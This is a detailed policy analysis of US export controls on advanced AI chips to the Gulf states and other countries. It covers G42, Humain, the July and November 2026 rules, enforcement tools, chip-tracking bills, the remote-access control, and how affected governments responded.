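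### Saudi Arabia and the UAE compared

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In group D:4; data center chips need a license | In group A:5 since July 2026; approved recipients need no license |
| Named companies | Humain, in the approval of November 2025 | G42, Core42 and eight American companies, in the July 2026 rule |
| Published conditions | General security and reporting duties | The same duties in the November 2025 approval; matching investment; G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" or reapply |
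| First reported delivery to the state-backed company | December 2025 | May 2026 |

Saudi Arabia's Humain seems to have received its first chips about five months before the UAE's G42, although the Commerce Department approved both companies on the same day. But the UAE already had a large stock of chips in Microsoft's data centers, and G42 currently doesn't have to wait for licenses.

The UAE has also published more than Saudi Arabia about its side of the agreement, including the framework for the Abu Dhabi campus. However, the detailed security requirements that the Commerce Department set in November 2025 are no clearer for the UAE's G42 than for Saudi Arabia's Humain.

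### What each new order requires

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) notes that the UAE was the first Arab country to join A:5. Saudi Arabia remained in D:4. Amazon can therefore ship GB300s to its own data center in the UAE without a license, but it needs one to ship the same chips to its data center in Riyadh.

Despite the presumption of approval for Saudi companies, Humain waited six months between announcing its first supercomputer and getting approval to buy the chips. It can now order chips within the licensed quantity, but a new project may require another application and negotiation.

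The license requirement gives the US government more control in Saudi Arabia than it has over approved companies in the UAE. Just Security notes that the government had used license conditions to restrict China's remote access to Emirati data centers, and that these restrictions ended when the licenses were no longer required. BIS can still include such conditions in every Saudi license. Its separate control on remote access applies in both countries.

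Saudi Arabia is also more exposed than the UAE to political changes in Washington. After Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, lawmakers renewed their push for several bills on chip controls. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worry the turmoil could make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. Soliman told Hancock that the Humain and G42 deals rest on agreements between governments, so he expects them to continue, though with less momentum. Even a modest delay could matter for Humain, which needs licenses for growth that G42 can currently pursue without them.

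### Why the UAE received better treatment

BIS gave reasons for favoring the UAE but did not explain why it left Saudi Arabia's status unchanged. Freifeld reports that BIS cited the UAE's help in the Iran war, its trade and investments, and decades of cooperation against Iran and Iran's allies, including the Houthis in Yemen.

Some of these reasons would also apply to Saudi Arabia. It led a military campaign against the Houthis from 2015, and the United States designated it a major non-NATO ally during the crown prince's visit. The two countries don't clearly differ on investment either. Saudi Arabia had pledged almost as much as the UAE had invested in the United States by BIS's count, although a pledge is worth less than money already invested.

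Support in the Iran war is therefore the most plausible of the official reasons. Just Security describes the July rule as partly a reward for "a close and vocal supporter" and adds that financial ties between G42's royal owner and the Trump family may have helped. In November 2025, before the war began, Mogielnicki had already described US-Emirati technology cooperation as established and deep. China is a less convincing explanation, since American officials had worried about both Gulf states' ties to Chinese companies.

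Just Security doubts that the United States can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both to ask for similar treatment. Saudi Arabia could offer more investment or stricter limits on Chinese suppliers. But if the UAE's help in the war was decisive, these offers might not be enough.

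## Whether the Gulf conditions can be enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish a breach of a security requirement it has written into an export license, because breaking a license condition violates the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The US government has no such power over a promise to invest in American data centers or to help against Iran. If a Gulf government did not keep such a promise, the US could only withhold or withdraw benefits.

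| Condition | Who can check it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the United States | Commerce Department and White House | Delays to later licenses |
| Distance from Chinese companies | BIS and the State Department | Loss of licenses or approved status; Entity List |
| Data center security | BIS; for G42, also Microsoft | Loss of licenses or approved status; fines |
| Control by American operators | BIS and the operators themselves | Fines and prosecution in the United States |
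| Diplomatic or military support | No agency; officials judge it politically | Less favorable treatment later |

### Checking the promises

In July 2026 the Emirati trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said that the UAE was ahead of schedule on its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Comparing megawatts may not settle whether the UAE has kept its promise to match the Abu Dhabi campus with American data centers, because it may "invest in, build or finance" them. A 10 percent stake in a 1-gigawatt site could count as 100 megawatts or as 1,000. The EAR set no penalty for missing such a target. In practice, the United States has applied pressure by delaying chip approvals. In October 2025 it approved chips for American companies in the UAE after the Emirati government agreed to reciprocal investments, Semafor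 reports, while G42 kept waiting.

An inspector can see whether a data center contains Huawei equipment, but ownership ties are harder to trace. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reporting that G42 had moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Both accounts could be accurate if G42 sold the holdings and another Abu Dhabi company now owns them. Neither government has published the definition that would determine whether this counts as distance from China.

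American operators are the easiest to hold to their obligations because they have staff and property in the United States. Microsoft also has a seat on G42's board and, according to TNW, the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. This gives the US government a second source of information, though Microsoft has a financial interest in G42, having invested $1.5 billion in it.

Nobody can audit military support in the same way. The UAE had already given the help against Iran that BIS cited in July 2026, so the exemption was partly a reward. A reward does not oblige the UAE to help in the next crisis, though it might help anyway to keep its new status.

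### The legal tools

License conditions give BIS the most detailed control. They can require an operator to report who uses its chips, turn away certain customers or admit inspectors, and they still apply after delivery. BIS can also suspend or revoke a license without notice, which stops further shipments but doesn't recover chips already delivered.

Since July 2026, G42 has received chips without a license, so BIS has no license to revoke or attach conditions to. BIS would instead have to remove G42 from the list of approved entities, which it could do quickly. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the arrangement is purely administrative, and BIS issued the July rule under a statute that exempts it from advance notice and public comment.

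If BIS does nothing, the approvals for G42 and Core42 end on April 6, 2027. Expiry is a stronger tool than removal in one respect, because G42 has to persuade officials to act, whereas removing a company requires somebody in the government to push for it. The approvals for Amazon, Microsoft and the other six American companies have no end date.

Approved companies remain subject to the separate controls on prohibited users and uses. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters to confirm that every end user, not only the purchaser, is on the list. Exporters do this before they ship, but a cloud company's customers can change soon afterward.

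The Entity List is the harshest of these tools. If BIS put G42 on it, suppliers would need a license even for replacement parts and many software updates. US officials once considered listing G42, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. Doing so would do more damage today, because G42 is building a data center for OpenAI and Microsoft is a shareholder. BIS took seventeen months after its inspection to list Megaspeed, which has far less political support than G42.

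BIS can also impose fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, said these penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Whether they are enough depends on the violation. The fine for illegally selling 35,000 GB300s, worth about $1 billion, could reach $2 billion. For a false or missing report with no sale attached, the maximum could be as low as $374,000, about the price of 13 GB300s.

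### After the chips arrive

Once a data center has its chips, the US government can no longer threaten to withhold them. Its remaining leverage comes from what the operator still needs, such as parts, software and above all the next generation of chips.

G42 is still likely to need many more chips than the Commerce Department has approved. The planned campus would hold about 1.75 million chips. If G42 owned a fifth of them, as it reportedly sought, it would need 350,000, ten times the number approved in November 2025. Chips also age quickly, so G42 would have to keep buying them to stay competitive. An expiry date therefore matters to G42 even if it fills its first buildings before April 2027.

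The July rule nonetheless gave G42 a reason to buy as many chips as it can in the 270 days before its approval runs out. Electricity limits how many it can run. The 200 megawatts that G42's subsidiary has finished on the campus could power about 70,000 chips, and that capacity is meant for OpenAI. G42 could store additional chips, but they would lose value over time.

The rule also weakened the US government's control over chips already in the country. License conditions generally end when the same goods no longer need a license, and according to Just Security, this ended the limits on China's remote access to Emirati data centers. BIS partly closed this gap four months later with its control on remote access.

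In Saudi Arabia, BIS has kept its leverage because Humain still needs licenses for new orders. But the licensing requirement slows deliveries, which could eventually lead Humain to look for other suppliers.

### How many inspectors does BIS have?

BIS relies on export control officers stationed abroad to visit buyers and check that goods are where they should be. It had only 11 in 2025, according to Congress.wiki (2025), a site that summarizes bills. That summer, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that his budget request would raise the number to 30, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that by its next request, BIS had 25 officers and wanted more than 65. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that the same request would add 290 enforcement agents and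 nearly double the agency's budget, from $235 million to $450 million.

In fiscal year 2024, the officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to a bill posted on Congress.wiki. With 11 officers, that is about 127 checks each, or one every two working days. The checks cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers' post-shipment checks cover less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (OIG 2026).

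Enforcement against theft is easier in the Gulf than these figures suggest, because the state-backed companies keep their chips in a few large buildings. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, so G42's 35,000 would fill about 486 racks, which an inspector could count in a day or two. BIS also has at least one officer in the UAE.

Finding out who uses the chips is much harder. A rack that serves a hospital in Dubai looks the same as one that trains a model for a Chinese company through an intermediary. To tell them apart, BIS needs customer records, usage logs, and staff who can judge whether both are genuine. The 38 specialized engineers in its budget request might help more here than additional officers would.

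Even with enough staff, BIS would still have to decide how to act on its findings. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department consult the other agencies that review licenses before it changes license conditions, and the department agreed. Consultation would make it harder for Commerce to relax a security requirement that the Defense Department had insisted on, but it would not apply to recipients who need no license.

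### Bills to track chips

Congress is close to requiring location verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

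Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them in the defense bill. As of December 4, the bill's final text was due within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

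The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or transferred within any foreign country. Because the duty would come from the export itself and not from a license, it would on its face cover shipments to the UAE, both to G42 and to American companies on the approved list. But if the president signed the bill in December 2026, the deadline would fall eight months after G42's current approval expires.

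The department could choose a mechanism based on inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. With signals, a trusted server times the chip's reply, a method BIS had already suggested in the diffusion rule. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 200 kilometers from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometers away, would take at least 64 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Abu Dhabi to answer in its place.

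The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the report, but its later actions support his account. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports. If Nvidia applies this requirement to Core42 and Humain, chips in the Gulf could be tracked before the law requires it.

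Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act calls for "periodic" audits but does not say they must be unannounced, so an operator might have time to hide a problem before an inspection. Rehman is not a lawyer, and the department could still order surprise visits. But no location check would reveal a Chinese customer remotely using chips that stay in Abu Dhabi.

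People who work in the data centers are more likely to notice such a customer. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for credible information about export violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The bill then went to the House.

### G42's own compliance system

G42 has built its own system, the Regulated Technology Environment, to monitor who uses its chips. A person familiar with the company's position told Semafor that the system was meant to exceed license conditions and provide "verifiable assurance against diversion". Helberg said in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. He called it unprecedented and suggested extending it to other members of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative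 on AI supply chains.

By spring, the first system was running and the second was less far along than Helberg's remarks implied. In its statement on the March working group meeting, quoted by Bloomberg Government, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" a common operating picture.

A system like this could give American officials far more information than an occasional visit. Its value depends on whether officials can see the underlying records or only G42's summary of them, and whether G42 could alter the records first. The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the "Assurance Compute Framework", its contribution to Pax Silica, and could shape the standards to suit its own chip purchases. Banks and airlines also run their own compliance systems, but their regulators write the rules and can inspect the records.

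The July 2026 rule mentions neither system, so G42 seems to have no duty under that rule to keep them running. It does have a strong incentive to do so until BIS decides what happens after April 2027.

### What did the United States gain?

Just Security makes the fullest case against the July rule, arguing that it is unclear what the United States received in return beyond the promise that G42 would become an American company. The US government lost legal authority over the data centers and some of its ability to see what happens inside them, which could make it harder to protect the weights of American models from theft. The analysis calls control over computing power potentially one of the country's most valuable geopolitical assets, and says the administration gave it away with little public notice.

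Under licensing, agencies also had to debate each large sale. Officials disagreed over G42 partly because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule doesn't allow for that debate. Supporters can say the rule ends a year of delays, but it also takes away a skeptical agency's chance to object.

Defending the administration's position, Helberg said that the United States wants to export AI chips, so a sale to the UAE is itself a gain and needs no matching concession. On this view, the benefits are revenue for American companies and a region that runs on American technology. In a statement on the UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said, "We are not hedging." Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security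 (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The embassy also cites the UAE's record with GlobalFoundries and nuclear energy. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing, has made classified chips for the US government for over 15 years. That shows the UAE can be a reliable investor, but the factories are in New York and Vermont, where American law applies and American inspectors can visit at will. The Emirati nuclear energy program is a closer comparison because its reactors are in the UAE. The country accepts international inspections of that program, but no equivalent inspections exist for AI chips.

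Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects the Gulf deals to last, but he wants the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements. Publishing them would help the defenders' case, because outsiders could then compare G42's conduct with its promises.

The critics' strongest objection is to the July rule itself. The United States had obtained its main concessions from the UAE earlier, when it could still refuse the next license. The rule gave up that power for at least nine months. Whether giving it up was worthwhile depends heavily on the value of Emirati help in the war, which is mostly secret, and on whether G42 actually comes under American ownership.

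### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Financial ties between Emirati officials and President Trump's family complicate enforcement. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity associated with him reportedly agreed to pay about $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, drawing on press reports, say Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

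A second deal involved MGX, which Tahnoon also leads. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using World Liberty's stablecoin USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, here one dollar. The issuer can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At a 4 percent return:

$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year

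Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of this, according to the Democrats' report. The income lasts only until the holder redeems the tokens.

The Democrats list ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE after the first deal and say these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The sequence alone does not establish one. Some of the decisions also helped many others. Dropping the diffusion rule freed dozens of countries from caps, while the UAE still needed licenses. When the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42, it approved the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain, and an Emirati stake in World Liberty doesn't explain the Saudi approval. The July 2026 rule fits the allegation better because it favored G42 and MGX by name, but the war could also explain its timing.

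Helberg rejected the allegation at the February hearing and disputed its premise that the UAE had needed special influence to get American chips. TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have acted improperly. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the July rule, and the Democrats' report includes no replies from World Liberty, MGX or G42.

Even without a secret bargain, the ties complicate enforcement. If inspectors found a serious breach at G42, officials whom the president can fire would have to decide whether to punish a company whose chairman is in business with the president's family. They might, but other governments and companies would have reason to doubt it.

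Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, condemned the July rule the day BIS released it. She called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In early December, senators voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skips a December 17 hearing, according to a headline on the site that published Faisal's article. The hearing's announced subject is Nvidia chips in China, not the UAE.

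## Which countries need a license since November 2026

The November 19, 2026 rule that repealed the diffusion rule also set the list of destinations to which exports now need a license. A Polish or Indian company can normally import advanced AI chips without one, while a Malaysian or Saudi company cannot. BIS went back to listing countries by name or group and set no limit on how many chips each may receive. It also added a control on data centers in every foreign country, listed or not, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

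### The list of destinations

The rule restores the license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. These groups mark concerns about national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 version, a country in one of these groups is exempt if it also belongs to trusted group A:5 or A:6. Israel is in D:4, but an exporter can ship H100s there without a license because Israel is also in A:6.

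BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. Singapore is also in A:6, so to cover it by putting it in another group, BIS would have had to deal with that exemption as well. The list had 47 destinations in January 2025 and should now have about 50, unless the groups have changed a good deal since.

For the five new countries, the requirement covers sales within the country as well as imports. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur needs a US license to sell a server with eight H100s to a Malaysian hospital. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had a 30-day grace period, under certain conditions.

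When BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 in July 2026, it relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement to keep requiring licenses for the country's data center chips. The repeal removed that requirement. BIS therefore had to name the UAE in the restored provision to keep requiring licenses from Emirati companies that are not on the approved list, as it had already done for weaker chips. The summary of the November rule, however, lists only the five new countries. G42's approval exempts it whether or not the UAE is named.

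### Why BIS added five countries

BIS gives the same reason for all five: the risk that chips will be diverted. The summary calls this risk "higher-than-normal", while the background section calls it "unacceptable". Those are different standards, because a country could well have more smuggling than average and still be an acceptable destination for most buyers.

The evidence of diversion is strongest for Southeast Asia, where both the Megaspeed case and the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records suggest it. Brazil played no comparable role in the Megaspeed case. BIS may have other information about Brazil, or it may have expected smugglers to move there once Southeast Asia became harder to use.

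Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list, so the secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which had a vote on validated end users under the diffusion rule, have no required role in that decision. There are no published criteria a government can meet to stay off the list, and Poland had the same complaint about the tiers.

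BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. A lower status could hurt more than the chip controls, because the country groups also affect trade in aircraft parts, machine tools and many other goods. BIS can also punish individual companies by putting them on the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to them.

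BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip from a designer it has not approved is a data center chip under 3A090.a unless the factory that makes or packages it shows otherwise. The November rule leaves the factory fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer is in one of the listed countries. A Singaporean start-up that orders a chip from TSMC for something other than data centers may now have more trouble getting it made.

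### The exemption for American companies

In the five new countries, a shipment needs no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the company exporting or transferring the chips must submit them.

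Suppose Oracle and a Malaysian cloud company each want to install 10,000 chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Oracle's supplier can ship at once and report the sale. The Malaysian company would have to apply for a license and wait, as would a German or Japanese company. Under the diffusion rule, companies headquartered in any of the 18 partner countries had advantages in the middle tier, but under this rule only companies headquartered in the US do.

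Oracle is also better off than under the diffusion rule, which would have blocked its plans for Malaysia by limiting each company to 7 percent of its computing power in any one country. The November rule has no such limit. CSIS had expected the diffusion rule to push local developers into leasing their buildings to American companies, and the November rule gives Malaysian developers the same incentive.

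US authorities can hold American companies to the rules more easily than foreign ones, but BIS can't infer who rents a company's chips from its American headquarters. American companies in the five countries therefore remain subject to the control on remote access.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, and said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

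The new rule gets around this by regulating the chips and leaving most of the old position on cloud services in place. A supplier needs a license to ship chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. For the H100, the threshold works out as:

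12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can rent out 757 H100s and stay just below the threshold. GB300s have 60,000 TPP each, so 200 of them reach it exactly. At 72 chips to a rack, the data center can rent out two full racks of GB300s without a license but needs one for a third.

The threshold is less than half the diffusion rule's annual limit for small orders. At their theoretical peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so no developer could train a leading model on them in a useful time. But they could run a trained model for many customers or train a small one.

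A Chinese developer might try to rent 10,000 H100s by spreading them over 14 data centers, but BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one large model across 14 sites would require roughly this kind of connection. Separate data centers could still answer users' questions without it, because each can run its own copy of the model. The control is therefore probably better at preventing large training runs than at limiting the use of finished models.

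BIS will review license applications case by case. The control applies whether or not the Chinese customer has a military purpose, which mattered under the May 2025 guidance. It also covers the weaker chips in 3A090.b. BIS normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here, so a foreign-made server containing a controlled chip is still subject to the rules.

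The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. Suppose that an operator in Johor bought 5,000 H100s in early 2026 and rents 2,000 of them to a developer in Beijing:

2,000 × 15,832 = 31,664,000 TPP

That is more than twice the threshold. If the operator was already providing this service when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. It could instead cut the rental to 757 chips and find other customers for the rest. If it does neither, it may "face future export restrictions". This threat would work best on operators that plan to expand, since those that don't need more advanced chips have less to lose. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of such earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may challenge them in their comments or in court.

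BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent more than 12 million TPP to suggest products to its customers. But the retailer can also use the same GPUs to train a language model at night, when fewer people are shopping, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

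The rule hardly uses the term "artificial intelligence". It refers instead to "super intelligence", or SI, and a footnote explains that Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", replaced the older term. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the new wording in its press release. An H100 from 2022 is now an "advanced SI semiconductor", but its classification and TPP have not changed.

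### How the five governments responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments rejected the rule outright. In their first statements, they mostly promised cooperation and asked what the rule would mean for local companies.

Singapore had the most reason to defend its reputation, since Megaspeed has its headquarters there. A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore would work to preserve "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Singapore and the US soon agreed to pursue arrangements for this, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026), but they did not announce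 an exemption.

Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Supermicro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If this is true, the United States is treating Singapore as a diversion risk after failing to share evidence that might have helped it prosecute smugglers.

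Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, has the most money at stake. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that operators should comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Before the rule, the trade ministry had already begun checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia.

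Johari's question about third parties matters because some of the planned data centers depend on Chinese customers. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that these projects may now be at risk. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. An operator that relies mainly on Chinese customers would need permission to serve them as well as an import license.

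By December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had taken a firmer position, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia can keep its market open to Chinese investors, but it can't give them Nvidia chips, because the license requirement binds the seller and everyone who later transfers the chip, whatever Malaysian law permits. If Malaysian officials refuse to help the United States find violations by investors whom their prime minister wants to protect, BIS might regard that as tolerating evasion.

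Thailand was the most accommodating. Kirida Bhaopichitr, its vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" and did not want the country to become a hub for moving American chips to China. The government would examine companies more closely, especially data centers. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects on operations and investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested and found empty server racks.

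Brazilian companies could normally import H100s without a license until November 2026, because Brazil was not on the 2023 country list and BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. They now need a license, but Brazil does not face the national limit of 790 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have set. Ang does not cover Brazil's reaction.

### What India, Poland and the EU were promised

India and the EU countries, including Poland, are not on the November list. The United States also made promises about chips to their governments, or received promises from them, but these are much weaker than the regulations.

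The EU made the largest pledge. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centers. At Reuters' estimate of about $1 billion for 35,000 GB300s, that would pay for:

40 × 35,000 = 1,400,000 GB300s

These chips would have 84 billion TPP, more than six times the combined allocations of the 17 EU members in the diffusion rule's middle tier. But private companies make most such purchases, and the EU cannot order them to buy from Nvidia. The EU also said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" chip exports once the requirements were in place. The European Commission said the political agreement behind the statement was not legally binding.

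Poland benefited mainly from the repeal itself. A company in Warsaw now faces the same destination rules as one in Berlin, which is what Polish ministers had asked for. That could change, because the secretary of commerce can add a single EU member to the list, which would divide the single market again.

In February 2026, India and the United States published a framework for an interim trade agreement, in which they said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. The framework did not specify a quantity of chips or guarantee that India would stay free of license requirements. The same month, India joined Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains.

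Membership in Pax Silica offers little protection from export controls. Singapore was among the first countries to sign its declaration, in December 2025, and BIS added Singapore to the license list eleven months later. The UAE also joined and received much better treatment, but under a separate rule that BIS justified largely on other grounds. Membership may give a government a better chance to argue its case in Washington, but it does not change the country's status under the EAR.

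President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies export complete AI packages, including chips, models, software and security. The government can support selected packages with financing and diplomacy. The order requires the companies to comply with US export controls, so a package that puts chips in a Malaysian company's data center still needs a license.

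Of these arrangements, only the EAR and the licenses issued under them create obligations that BIS can enforce against a company. They also bind BIS until it changes them. No foreign government in this group has a treaty right to American chips. An Indian company that orders GB300s for delivery in 2028 has no guarantee that India will still be off the list by then.

### One order in five countries

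Suppose that a company orders 10,000 GB300s for a data center in its own country:

10,000 × 60,000 = 600,000,000 TPP

This is equivalent to about 37,900 H100s and would cost nearly $300 million. It is far above the diffusion rule's annual small-order limit of 448 GB300s per buyer, and it would have used 76 percent of a country's allocation through 2027. The table compares that rule, had BIS enforced it, with the rules in force in December 2026. The comparison applies to a buyer that has no parent company in China or another D:5 country and will not rent more than 12 million TPP to companies based there.

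| Buyer | January 2025 rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company | License, using 76% of Poland's allocation | No license |
| Indian company | License, using 76% of India's allocation | No license |
| Malaysian company | License, using 76% of Malaysia's allocation | License, no country cap |
| Saudi company | License, using 76% of Saudi Arabia's allocation | License, no country cap |
| G42 in the UAE | License, using 76% of the UAE's allocation | No license until April 6, 2027 |

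Under the diffusion rule, any of the five could have avoided using the allocation by becoming a national validated end user. The ceiling for that status in early 2025 was 10,550 GB300s, so the order would have fit from the start. If a second company in the same country had placed an identical order without that status, the order would have exceeded the allocation, and BIS would generally have refused it.

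In December 2026, the second company in Poland or India can buy the chips without applying for a license. In Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, it has to apply, as the first one did. The exception is Saudi Arabia's Humain, which can use any remaining part of its approval for 35,000 GB300s. A second company in the UAE cannot use G42's exemption and would have to apply for its own place on the approved list if it needs a license.
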